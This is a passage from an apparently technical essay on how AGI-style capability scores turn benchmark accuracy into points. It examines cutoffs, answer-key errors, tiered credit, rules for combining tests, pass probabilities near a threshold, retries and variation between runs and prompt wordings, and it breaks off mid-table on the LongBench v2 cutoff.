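| English Literature | 2021 to 2022 | 44% to 78% | 5% to 17% |
| Chemistry | 2022 to 2023 | 54% to 75% | 12.5% to 16% |
| US History | 2023 to 2024 | 48% to 72% | 11% to 13% |

Pass rates also depend on who takes an exam, but cohorts rarely change enough to explain jumps of 20 to 35 points. Most of the increase in chemistry and US history was in scores of 3 and 4, so the AGI score's cutoff of 5 was affected less than the pass rates suggest. The share of 5s did more than triple in English literature, but the scheme doesn't use that exam.

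If a rating scheme uses "a 5 on AP Chemistry" as its cutoff, the cutoff changes with these revisions. A model could fail before a reset and pass after it with the same answers. Evaluators can record the exam year and raw marks along with the final score so that later readers can apply either standard.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key can make even a well-chosen cutoff stricter than intended. If a share *e* of the items have wrong keys, a system that answers those items correctly is marked wrong on them, so its accuracy can be at most 1 − *e*. To exceed a cutoff *c*, it must get more than *c*/(1 − *e*) of the remaining items right. Suppose 20 of the 400 items in the running example have wrong keys. Such a system then needs 341 of the remaining 380, or 89.7%, to score above the 85% cutoff. With 60 wrong keys, a system that answered every item correctly would score exactly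 85% and fail.

The AGI score requires over 85% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in its validation set were wrong. A system that matched none of the wrong labels could score at most about 94%, and to pass it would have to get roughly 90% of the correctly labelled images right. In practice a system can match some wrong labels, especially if its training data contained the same mistakes, which would make the cutoff easier to reach and the result harder to interpret.

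The margin is tighter on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with a cutoff of 95%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked its 1,319 test questions by inspecting those on which at least one leading model disagreed with the answer key. They removed 110 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and corrected the answers to another 10. A system must match the original key on 1,254 questions to exceed 95%, so even if it solved all 1,199 of the others, it would have to match the key on 55 of these 120 faulty ones. Strong models do exceed 95%, because an ambiguous question often has one likely reading. But at that level, much of the difference between models can come from how they interpret faulty questions.

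Some of the human-level tests had a check of this kind before release. Crowd workers verified FANToM's answers, and the researchers removed the question sets marked as erroneous, about 8.6% of the total. If those sets had stayed in with wrong answers, a perfect system would have scored about 91%, less than four points above the cutoff. In the LogiQA study, all three postgraduates missed the same 5% of questions. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have missed only about 0.3% of the questions. Evidently some questions were much harder than others or had wrong answer keys, but the published averages don't show which. Speech recognition leaves more room for label errors, since errors in the Deep Speech 2 reference transcripts rarely exceeded 1% and the stricter cutoff is a 5.83% error rate.

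### Necessary and sufficient cutoffs

A system that misses a necessary cutoff, like those for commonsense, cannot get the points, and a system that meets a sufficient one, like the arithmetic cutoff, gets them. Passing a necessary cutoff or failing a sufficient one leaves the question open. Neighbouring abilities can have different kinds of cutoff. In deduction, 86% on LogiQA 2.0 is sufficient, so a grader could still give the two points to a system that scored 84% if other evidence supported it. In theory of mind, the FANToM and ToMBench cutoffs are necessary, so a grader could not give the points to a system that narrowly missed either one.

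Some wording is weaker still, such as the statement that an accuracy above 55% on LongBench v2 "suggests proficiency". This leaves the grader to decide whether a score above the cutoff earns credit and whether a score below it rules credit out. A scheme could reduce this discretion by giving each test two cutoffs, such as no credit below 80% and full credit above 90%, with a written judgment in between. The appendices do not pair their cutoffs in this way.

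OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists GPT-4's scores as a 5 in AP Biology and a 4 in both AP Chemistry and AP Physics 2. The AGI score gives one point for proficiency in one science and two points for proficiency in two or more. On the exam cutoffs alone, GPT-4 would earn one point, for biology, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it two. Their rules allow this because a 5 is sufficient for proficiency but not required, so they could judge the model proficient in another science by other means.

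GPT-4 received no points for calculus, although OpenAI reported that it scored a 4 in AP Calculus BC, the more advanced of the two AP calculus exams. The appendix sets no cutoff for calculus, but it offers one point for "rudimentary" ability, which it describes as solving computational problems from the easier exam, Calculus AB. A 4 on the harder exam seems to be good evidence of that. GPT-4's 4 in chemistry is not quite equivalent to its 4 in calculus. The chemistry score put it between the 71st and 88th percentiles, and the calculus score between the 43rd and 59th, because many calculus candidates do very well. Still, a grader who relied on the exam results could reasonably have given one point each for science and calculus, instead of two for science and none for calculus. The total would have been the same, but the profile would have shown a model with some calculus and a less complete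 knowledge of science.

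## Partial credit, tiers and rules for combining tests

The calculus point that GPT-4 might have earned was for "rudimentary" ability and is half the credit available for calculus. A tier is a step of partial credit like this, with its own cutoff. Hendrycks and colleagues use tiers for some abilities, and for others they count how many of several tests a system passes.

### Tiers within one ability

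Each of the five areas of mathematics has two tiers of difficulty, worth one point each. In algebra, "rudimentary" means the level of the SAT, an American university admissions test, and "proficient" means the level of state and national school competitions. In arithmetic, the lower tier covers calculations with numbers of up to five digits, and the upper tier covers word problems. GPT-4 got two points for arithmetic, one each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. If both points in each area had required proficiency, its mathematics score would have been 2 instead of 4.

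A system that reaches the upper tier gets both points, which assumes that anyone who can do the harder problems can do the easier ones. This is usually a safe assumption for people, but less so for language models, which can set up a word problem correctly and still make a mistake in long division without a calculator. A model that makes such mistakes can still earn both arithmetic points with a high enough score on word problems. The reading comprehension rating avoids this assumption by giving separate points for sentences, paragraphs and documents.

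Raven's matrices also have tiers, but the cutoffs apply to a single result instead of to easier and harder material. Hendrycks and colleagues measure the system's percentile in a human population on two private sets of puzzles and average the two percentiles. An average below the 50th percentile earns no points, an average from the 50th up to the 90th earns one, and an average at the 90th or above earns two. They score puzzles presented in words separately from those presented in images.

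Because the results on the two sets are averaged, a strong result on one can make up for a weaker result on the other. A system at the 98th and 82nd percentiles gets two points, the same as one at the 90th on both. But a strong result in words cannot make up for a weaker one in images, or vice versa. A system at the 99th percentile in words and the 49th in images gets two points in total, while one at the 90th and 50th gets three, even though its average percentile is lower.

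These tiers are also strict by human standards. If people's averaged percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, half would get no points in a given format, 40% would get one and 10% would get two. The mean would be 0.6 points per format, or 1.2 out of four across the two formats. GPT-5's two points are half the maximum, but more than an average member of the comparison group would earn.

### Rules for several tests

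Many abilities have several tests, so the designers need a rule for combining the results. An all-of rule gives credit only if the system passes every test, while a some-of rule gives credit if it passes a set number of them.

| Ability | What the system can pass | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 3 subjects | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| History | 4 subjects | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
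| Social science | 5 subjects | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Visual generation | 3 tasks | 1 for each |
| Perception | 5 tasks | 2 for one, 4 for all five |
| Visual reasoning | 5 benchmarks and similar skills | 2 for all, otherwise 0 |
| Spatial scanning | Mazes, counting, map routes and similar skills | 1 for all, otherwise 0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues cap the science score at two points because they want to test for "appreciable knowledge" of science, not knowledge of every subject. A system that knows chemistry and biology but no physics therefore gets full credit. Rules can also be nested, as in the two-exam standard for physics, which is an all-of rule inside a some-of rule.

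The perception rule has five tasks: recognising images, captioning images, spotting anomalies in images, captioning clips and spotting anomalies in videos. The appendix gives two points for proficiency at one task and four for all five, but does not mention two, three or four tasks. Read literally, the rule gives a system that passes four tasks the same two points as a system that passes one, though a grader might reasonably give it three. GPT-5 got two points, and the published score doesn't show how many tasks it passed.

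### How the rules change the chance of credit

A system's pass probability is the chance that it clears the cutoff on one run of a test, given its true accuracy. If the results of *n* tests are independent and the system has the same pass probability *p* on each, an all-of rule gives credit with probability *pⁿ*. For five tests with a pass probability of 0.8 each, this is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. To have an 80% chance of passing all five, the system would need a pass probability of about 0.96 on each.

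For a some-of rule that requires at least *k* passes, the probability is

P(at least *k* of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *pʲ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tests out of *n*. With two of five tests at 0.5 each, it is easier to count the failures. The system passes no tests with probability 1/32 and exactly one with probability 5/32, so it gets credit with probability 26/32, or 0.81.

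| Pass probability on each test | Two of three | Two of four | Two of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | 0.77 |

The three some-of columns match the rules for science, history and social science. A system with a 50% chance of passing each subject would get full credit for science half the time and for social science about four times out of five, although both are worth two points. The number of tests therefore affects how demanding a rule is, even if the cutoffs stay the same. Adding a sixth visual reasoning benchmark, also with a pass probability of 0.8, would lower the chance of credit from 0.33 to 0.26. Adding a sixth social science subject would raise the chance of full credit from 0.81 to 0.89.

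The perception rule has no instructions for grading a system that passes two, three or four of the five tasks. A system with a pass probability of 0.8 on each task has a 67% chance of getting one of those results.

Correlation between tests changes these figures. Suppose that with probability *r* all five tests have the same outcome, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two tests is then *r*. At *r* = 0.5, the chance of passing all five tests at 0.8 each rises from 0.33 to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.56. The chance of passing at least two of five at 0.5 each falls from 0.81 to 0.66. With perfect correlation, all five tests always have the same outcome, so the two chances become 0.8 and 0.5. Positive correlation therefore makes an all-of rule easier to satisfy and usually makes a lenient some-of rule harder. Negative correlation can do the reverse. In the extreme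 case, a system that always fails exactly one of the five tests, with each equally likely to be the one it fails, passes each test 80% of the time but never passes all five.

How much correlation to assume between tests depends on what is being estimated. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the abilities they rate depend on one another, and a system that is good at one visual test is usually good at others. An estimate of the share of future systems that will pass all five should therefore assume substantial correlation. For a single system with fixed true accuracies, scores vary mostly through luck with the particular questions and answers. Tests with different questions share little of that luck, so independence is a fair approximation unless something like a badly written prompt affects them all.

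### Level scales

A level scale is a tier system with more tiers. On 3 June 2025, the OECD released its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI as of November 2024. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the levels. Level 1 covers problems that researchers solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The experts look for the highest level at which AI performs reliably, and use their own judgment where no good test exists.

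To reach a level, a system must have "most aspects" of the capability described there, with no set number. For language, models such as GPT-4o met most of the level 3 description, but they invented facts, struggled with analytical reasoning and could not learn as they went along. The OECD experts put them at the bottom of level 3. For problem solving, language models met some of the level 3 requirements, but the experts thought hallucinations made them too brittle and kept the rating at 2. In vision, a few systems showed limited level 4 abilities, but not reliably enough to raise the rating above 3.

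The level does not show which parts of the description a system lacks. GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, are both at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has a strong memory for social information but no body and limited social perception. Social robots like AIBO have a body and basic perception, but much simpler problem-solving skills.

The OECD also writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, which is stricter than "most". It explains that the ratings describe the general state of the art, and that a particular system may lack some aspects. On the creativity scale, for example, the level 3 rating relies on systems such as AlphaZero, a program that found surprising strategies in board games. The experts consider language models typical level 2 systems, so applying the published 3 to a chatbot would overrate it.

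A weakness's effect on a rating also depends on where the designers placed it on the scales. Hallucination is a problem to solve by level 5 on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, but the metacognition scale requires critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* uses the indicators to calculate how far AI is from the abilities each occupation requires, so a borderline rating for language could also change which jobs look exposed.

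Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI that uses percentiles instead of descriptions. Level 0 is "No AI", and an Emerging system, one level up, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Exceptional systems perform at least at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The comparison group for each task includes only people who have the skill, so the group for English writing would exclude anyone who isn't fluent. The 50th percentile of this group can therefore be a much higher standard than that of the whole population.

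A general system gets a level if it reaches that level's percentile on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, and leave the exact figure as an open research question. An uneven system's level can depend heavily on that figure. Suppose a system's percentiles on ten tasks are 99, 97, 95, 93, 92, 91, 70, 60, 55 and 20. If a simple majority is enough, the system is Expert, because six results are at or above 90. If nine of the ten tasks must qualify, it is Competent. If all ten must, it is no higher than Emerging.

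In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar systems Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They classified these systems as Emerging AGI overall and recommended that developers publish each model's mix of levels in its documentation.

The scale has five performance levels above "No AI" but only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticized this two-way split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five levels of generality instead. Their proposal gives partial credit for breadth as well as for performance.

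By contrast, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies an all-of rule to whole levels. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores each family by its worst result. A system reaches a level only if every family's score meets the threshold for that level. With five families of three tests each, a system that had a 0.9 chance of passing each test independently would reach the level only 21% of the time. Because one weak result is enough to keep a system from reaching a level, the level is a poor guide to what the system does well.

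### Rounding loss and the number of steps

Adding steps reduces the amount of progress that a rating ignores. Suppose that the fair credit for an accuracy *a* is the straight line *Aa*, where *A* is the allotment. A scheme with *K* equal steps has cutoffs at 1/*K*, 2/*K* and so on up to 1, and gives

*c(a)* = (*A*/*K*) × ⌊*Ka*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Rounding down removes less than one whole step, so the system always loses less than *A*/*K* points. If accuracies are spread evenly, the average loss is half of that.

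| Equal steps for a two-point allotment | Loss is below | Model A (84%) | Model B (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.70 |

The drawback of more steps is more boundaries. Models A and B get different credit with seven steps, because one cutoff is at 85.7%, but the same credit with ten. If the cutoffs keep the same spacing but their position is random, two systems whose accuracies differ by a small amount *d* have a probability *Kd* of being on different sides of a boundary, in which case their credit differs by *A*/*K*. The average difference is the product, *Ad*, so adding steps makes differences more frequent but smaller without changing their average. For Models A and B, that average is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 points, the same as under the straight line.

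The limit on the loss applies only if the steps are equal, and designers often have reasons to make them unequal. For example, equal steps require a perfect score for full credit, which rarely makes sense if some questions have wrong answer keys. With cutoffs at 60% and 85%, worth one point each, a system at 59.75% gets nothing instead of the 1.2 points the straight line would give it, and a system just above 85% gets 2 points instead of 1.7.

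### Estimating how hard each step is

All of these designers decide in advance where the steps go. In 1982, the Australian psychometrician Geoff Masters published the partial credit model, which estimates the difficulty of each step from test results. It belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate test answers to an underlying ability. Burnell and colleagues suggest using a model from this family to score AI systems, but they don't specify which one.

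The model places the ability of a system, *θ*, and the difficulty of each step, *δ*, on the same scale. For a task worth up to *m* points, the odds of scoring *k* rather than *k* − 1 depend on the difference between them:

ln [P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)] = *θ* − *δₖ*, for *k* = 1, …, *m*.

A step's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a system is equally likely to get the score just below the step and the score just above it. Suppose algebra has two steps, with difficulties −1 and 1. A system with ability 0 scores 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. At ability 1, the probabilities are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, and the expected score rises from 1.00 to 1.41.

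In practice, software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the scores of many systems on many tasks. The estimates can show that a tier does little to distinguish systems. If almost every system that can solve the SAT problems can also solve the competition problems, the second step may have a lower estimated difficulty than the first. If the two difficulties in the example were reversed, a system with ability 0 would score 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and 1 would not be the most likely score at any ability. Psychometricians disagree about whether a reversal means that the scoring is faulty or only that few test-takers get the middle score.

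GPT-4's results in mathematics suggest that steps worth the same number of points can differ in difficulty. GPT-4 earned the second point in arithmetic but not the first in geometry or calculus. But two published profiles are far too few to estimate 47 sets of difficulties. Even fifty AI models would provide less information than fifty people, since many would share a developer, training data or methods. Estimating the difficulties also wouldn't determine how many points a step deserves, because a difficult step can be unimportant.

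### Whether part of an ability deserves credit

Hendrycks and colleagues allow partial credit in mathematics but not for common sense or visual reasoning. One objection to partial credit is that a system can have parts of an ability without having the whole. For example, a system at the lower tier in all five areas of mathematics would get half the points without being proficient in any of them. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. According to the OECD, skills shown in narrow applications may also be hard to combine in one general system.

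Partial success can also come from a different ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that hide weaknesses, such as a very long context window used in place of long-term memory. A system that recalls last week's instructions only because they are still in its context has not stored them, and this method takes more computation and becomes unreliable as the weeks go by. The tests of memory storage therefore start a new session.

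One reply is that people are also uneven, and we don't conclude that someone lacks general intelligence because they have a poor sense of direction. Morris and colleagues argue that broad but imperfect generality has real effects, and that evaluators should judge what a system can do, not the process behind it. On that view, a workaround earns credit for as long as it works. They still set a minimum, since they don't think a model performs well enough to count as AGI if its code or mathematics isn't reliably correct.

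Much of the disagreement is about how real tasks use the parts. Suppose a system has five skills and each works 80% of the time, independently of the others. If every job needs all five, the system completes about a third of its jobs, and an all-of rule describes it well. If each job needs only one, the system completes 80% of them, and an all-of rule that gives it no credit is misleading. The memory tests include examples of both. A system that remembers nine of the ten steps of a cipher will probably encrypt a message incorrectly, but one that remembers nine of the ten items on a shopping list is still useful.

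By this standard, the all-of rule for visual reasoning is hard to defend, because reading a chart seldom depends on reading a clock or mentally folding a cube. The rule makes more sense if the two points are for a single ability that all of these tasks should draw on, but then the designers need evidence that such an ability exists in machines. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by publishing the result of each test beside the points, so that readers can see whether GPT-5's two points for perception came from one task or four.

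## Why a rating jumps when accuracy is near the cutoff

In the running example, Models A and B scored 84% and 86% on a 400-item test with a cutoff of "above 85%", and only Model B received the two points. Suppose that 84% and 86% are the models' true accuracies, and that each model takes a new 400-item test. Only Model B deserves the points, but both models are so close to the cutoff that chance will often put their scores on the wrong side of it.

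### Pass probability on one test

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* items at random from a very large pool, and the system answers each one once. The items can differ in difficulty. Because the draw is random, each answer is right with probability *p*, the system's true accuracy, and the number of right answers *X* follows a binomial distribution. If the system needs at least *m* right answers to clear the cutoff, its pass probability is

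*q* = P(*X* ≥ *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *pʲ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *m* to *n*.

With *n* = 400 and *m* = 341, *q* is 0.27 for Model A and 0.70 for Model B. If their results are independent, the chance that Model B passes and Model A fails is only 51%. Both models pass 19% of the time, neither passes 22% of the time, and only Model A passes the remaining 8% of the time.

The normal approximation is easier to calculate by hand. The number of right answers has a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)), so

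*q* ≈ 1 − Φ((*m* − 0.5 − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The 0.5 allows for the fact that *X* is a whole number. Model B's mean is 344 and its standard deviation is 6.9, so 340.5 is half a standard deviation below the mean and *q* is about 0.69, slightly less than the exact value. For Model A the approximation gives 0.27.

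The standard deviation of the observed accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 1.8 percentage points on this test. A test four times as long would halve the standard deviation. The table gives exact pass probabilities for three test lengths.

| True accuracy | 100 items | 400 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |
| 82% | 0.18 | 0.05 | Under 0.01 |
| 84% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
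| 85% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 86% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 88% | 0.78 | 0.96 | Over 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.93 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

On the 400-item test, the pass probability rises from 5% to 95% between true accuracies of about 82% and 88%. This range is about twelve points wide with 100 items and less than three points wide with 2,000. A longer test does not help a system exactly at the cutoff, because its chance of passing stays close to one half at any length. If someone tested the two models by hand on 40 examples, Model A would pass 36% of the time and Model B 50%.

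### Disagreement between runs

If a system has probability *q* of passing a test, the probability that it passes one of two independent tests and fails the other is 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is 40% for Model A and 42% for Model B. It peaks at 50%, when *q* = 0.5, and falls quickly as the system's true accuracy moves away from the cutoff. It is 8% at a true accuracy of 88% and about 0.2% at 90%.

The size of the disagreement depends on the credit function. With a single step, Model B gets either 2 points or 0, with a standard deviation of 2√(*q*(1 − *q*)), or 0.92 points. With the straight line, the standard deviation is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 0.035 points. The step makes the credit about 26 times as variable for the same answers.

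Averaged over many tests, Model A earns 0.55 points under the step and Model B earns 1.40. Averaging turns the step into an S-curve in true accuracy, with a steepness that depends on the length of the test. But the 0.85-point gap is still far larger than the 0.04-point gap under the straight line. A published rating usually comes from one test, so readers see a 0 or a 2, not the average.

### Retrying until a system passes

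The rule for repeated attempts matters as much as the cutoff. If an evaluator allows *k* independent attempts and counts the ability as passed if any succeeds, the chance of getting the points is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, where *q* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| True accuracy | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
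| 84% | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 86% | 0.70 | 0.97 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

Model A is more likely to get the points with five attempts than Model B is with one. This can happen without cheating, such as when a developer reruns a test after changing the prompt or fixing a software fault, and stops once the model passes. If developers rerun tests only after failures, the published ratings will be too high.

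Retrying individual questions, by contrast, raises the accuracy itself. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the 500 software problems of SWE-Bench-Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It would score 52.9% if a problem counted as solved when any of five attempts succeeded, and 15.5% if all five had to succeed. A 50% cutoff therefore means little unless the scheme also fixes the number of attempts.

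### Classification consistency in human testing

Exam boards have dealt with this problem for decades, since they also turn scores into passes and failures. *CASMA Research Report 13* (2022) gives the usual definitions. Classification consistency is how often two parallel versions of a test put people in the same category. Classification accuracy is how often the observed category matches the category the true score would give.

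For a single system, consistency is 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 60% for Model A and 58% for Model B. Accuracy is 73% for Model A, which should fail, and 70% for Model B, which should pass.

Boards usually report these figures for a whole group of candidates. Suppose eleven models have true accuracies of 80%, 81% and so on up to 90%. On the 400-item test, their ratings have an average consistency of 82% and an average accuracy of 87%. The five models from 83% to 87% account for nearly nine-tenths of the expected disagreements. A group with more models far from the cutoff would have higher consistency on the same test, so a high group figure is little evidence that Model B's own rating is consistent.

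Few people will sit an exam twice, and those who do remember the first sitting, so psychometricians usually estimate consistency from one test. *CASMA Research Report 7* (2021) describes a method that Michael Subkoviak published in 1976, which applies the binomial model to each candidate separately and then averages the results. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, extended this to tests with any kind of scoring, including weighted totals. They first use the reliability of the scores to find an effective test length, the number of right-or-wrong items that would be equally reliable. They then estimate the distribution of true scores and use it to estimate how often a second version of the test would classify candidates the same way as the first. When they checked the method, most estimates were within one percentage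 point of the actual values, according to *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores* (1995).

AI evaluators can use the same method, but they need to be clear about what it estimates. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, applied it to a language model grading short science answers against ten-point checklists. With a pass mark of five points, the model's pass-or-fail decisions matched the correct ones 93% of the time, but the Livingston–Lewis estimate of accuracy was only 81%. Even for perfectly graded answers, the estimate was 78%. The method treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set, so it counts chance in the selection of points as error. It is therefore a poor measure of a grader but suits an ability rating much better, because the question there is whether a pass would survive a different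 selection of items.

### The cost of dichotomizing

Statisticians have long warned against dichotomizing, which means turning a continuous measurement into two categories. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, write that splitting a variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. They write that the loss can be quite small with four or five categories, but they prefer to keep the variable continuous.

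How much information an ability rating loses by using a pass threshold depends on how far the systems are from the cutoff. To find out which of Models A and B is better using 400-item tests, an evaluator needs about 1.4 times as many tests when comparing pass rates as when comparing average accuracies, which is close to the loss from a median split. For two models with true accuracies of 88% and 90%, the evaluator needs about 20 times as many, because both models nearly always pass. A pass threshold loses the least information close to the cutoff, where its results are also least stable.

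Altman and Royston accept that labels such as "hypertensive" are useful in treating patients, but they object to using the categories in analysis when the measurements are available. Similarly, a pass can be a sensible basis for a decision between two options, such as whether to let a system transcribe medical notes. Someone comparing models would lose less information by using the accuracies.

### Variation between runs on the same items

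The binomial model assumes that every test uses new items. Most published repetitions reuse the same items, so they measure only how much a model's answers vary between runs. This variation can be small. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, describes three runs of each model on each benchmark, differing only in random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one percentage point. The standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less on the larger benchmarks, but 3.1 points on a test of long documents.

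*LED-BENCH* (2026) tested eleven models three times each on engineering drawings and reported standard deviations from 0.3 to 3.0 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so some of the difference between the models' standard deviations is due to chance.

Scores vary more between runs on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model made from DeepSeek-R1 had a standard deviation across seeds of 4.8 points on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, and 0.3 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. The model averaged 84.9% on MATH500, so even that small variation could move it back and forth across an 85% cutoff. For the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft's researchers ran several models 50 times each on AIME 2025. They found wide ranges of accuracy and warned that two separate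 sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts from three models, each with two sets of supporting software and two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In each of the twelve combinations, the best of ten runs beat the worst by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. A temperature of zero did not consistently reduce the variation, and some standard deviations at zero exceeded 1.5 points. In theory, a model at zero should always give the same answer, but small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations can change a word, and an agent that writes one different word early on may end up with a different solution.

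### Variation from the choice of items

Reruns on the same items estimate what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, but true accuracy covers new items too. If *pᵢ* is the chance of answering item *i* correctly, the variance of the observed accuracy has two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*n* + variance of *pᵢ*/*n*.

The part with *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) comes from the model giving different answers to the same item, and averaging over reruns reduces it. The other part comes from the selection of items, and reruns don't change it.

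In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. For the median model, only about a quarter of the variance of a single run came from answers changing between runs, so unlimited reruns would narrow its confidence interval by just 14%.

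Treating all 495 runs with one prompt as independent gives a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used a low temperature. A higher one would probably increase the share of variance that comes from answers changing between runs. For the coding agents, an average accuracy of 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that this share is about half.

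If a quarter is right for the running example, two runs of Model B on the same 400 items would disagree about 20% of the time, compared with 42% on new items. Five attempts on the same items would give Model A about a 49% chance of at least one pass, compared with 80% on new items. Reusing the items makes a rating look more stable and limits the benefit of retrying, but it doesn't change the chance that the original rating was wrong.

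Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that changing answers usually contributed more variation than the choice of questions. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but Wang compared two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has less effect on the gap between them. A cutoff does not fall when the questions happen to be hard. Evaluators can therefore be fairly sure that Model B beats Model A on a test and still be unsure whether either one should get the points for reaching the cutoff.

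### Variation from wording and format

Prompt wording adds variation that the binomial formula leaves out. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports how rewording the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, changed the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Across all the rewordings, accuracy fell by only 0.12%, but it rose by 1.92% when the questions were put in a formal style and fell by 1.6% when words were replaced with synonyms. The difference between those two versions is larger than the gap between Models A and B.

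Changes in format can have much larger effects. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, created about 20 rewordings of each problem, and used a language model to discard any that changed the answer. They then tested eight open models on the rewordings. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original arithmetic problems in GSM8K. It would score 99.2% if a problem counted when the model solved at least one version, and 38.2% if it had to solve every version. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the gap between these two scores was 74.7 points.

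These extremes take the best or worst version of each problem separately, so they overstate how much a whole-test score would move. The score on a test with one random rewording per problem would fall much nearer the middle. With 20 chances to fail, even occasional mistakes produce a very low worst case. But the strong models lost far more from rewording than they gained, so their scores on the original wording may be somewhat inflated.

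Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the variation in scores came from rigid answer matching, which marks a correct answer wrong if it uses unexpected words. Scores varied much less when another language model judged the answers. An evaluator who finds that changing the prompt has a large effect on scores should read some of the answers before concluding that the ability is fragile.

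*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions changed models' accuracies but largely preserved their ranking. This is reassuring for a leaderboard but less so for a rating with a fixed cutoff. If paraphrasing lowers every model's accuracy by three points, the ranking stays the same, but every model that had cleared the cutoff by less than three points loses its credit.

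### The 55% cutoff on LongBench v2

A system earns the AGI score's point for reading long documents by exceeding the 55% cutoff on *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024). The test has 503 four-option questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, so a system needs 277 right answers to pass. Near the cutoff, the standard deviation of a system's observed accuracy is 2.2 percentage points.

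The table shows how often a system would clear the cutoff on a new set of 503 questions if its true accuracy equaled each of several published scores. The first three scores come from Bai and colleagues. The last comes from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), in which the Korean company SK Telecom compares its A.X K2 model with three others.

| Published score | Accuracy | Pass probability |
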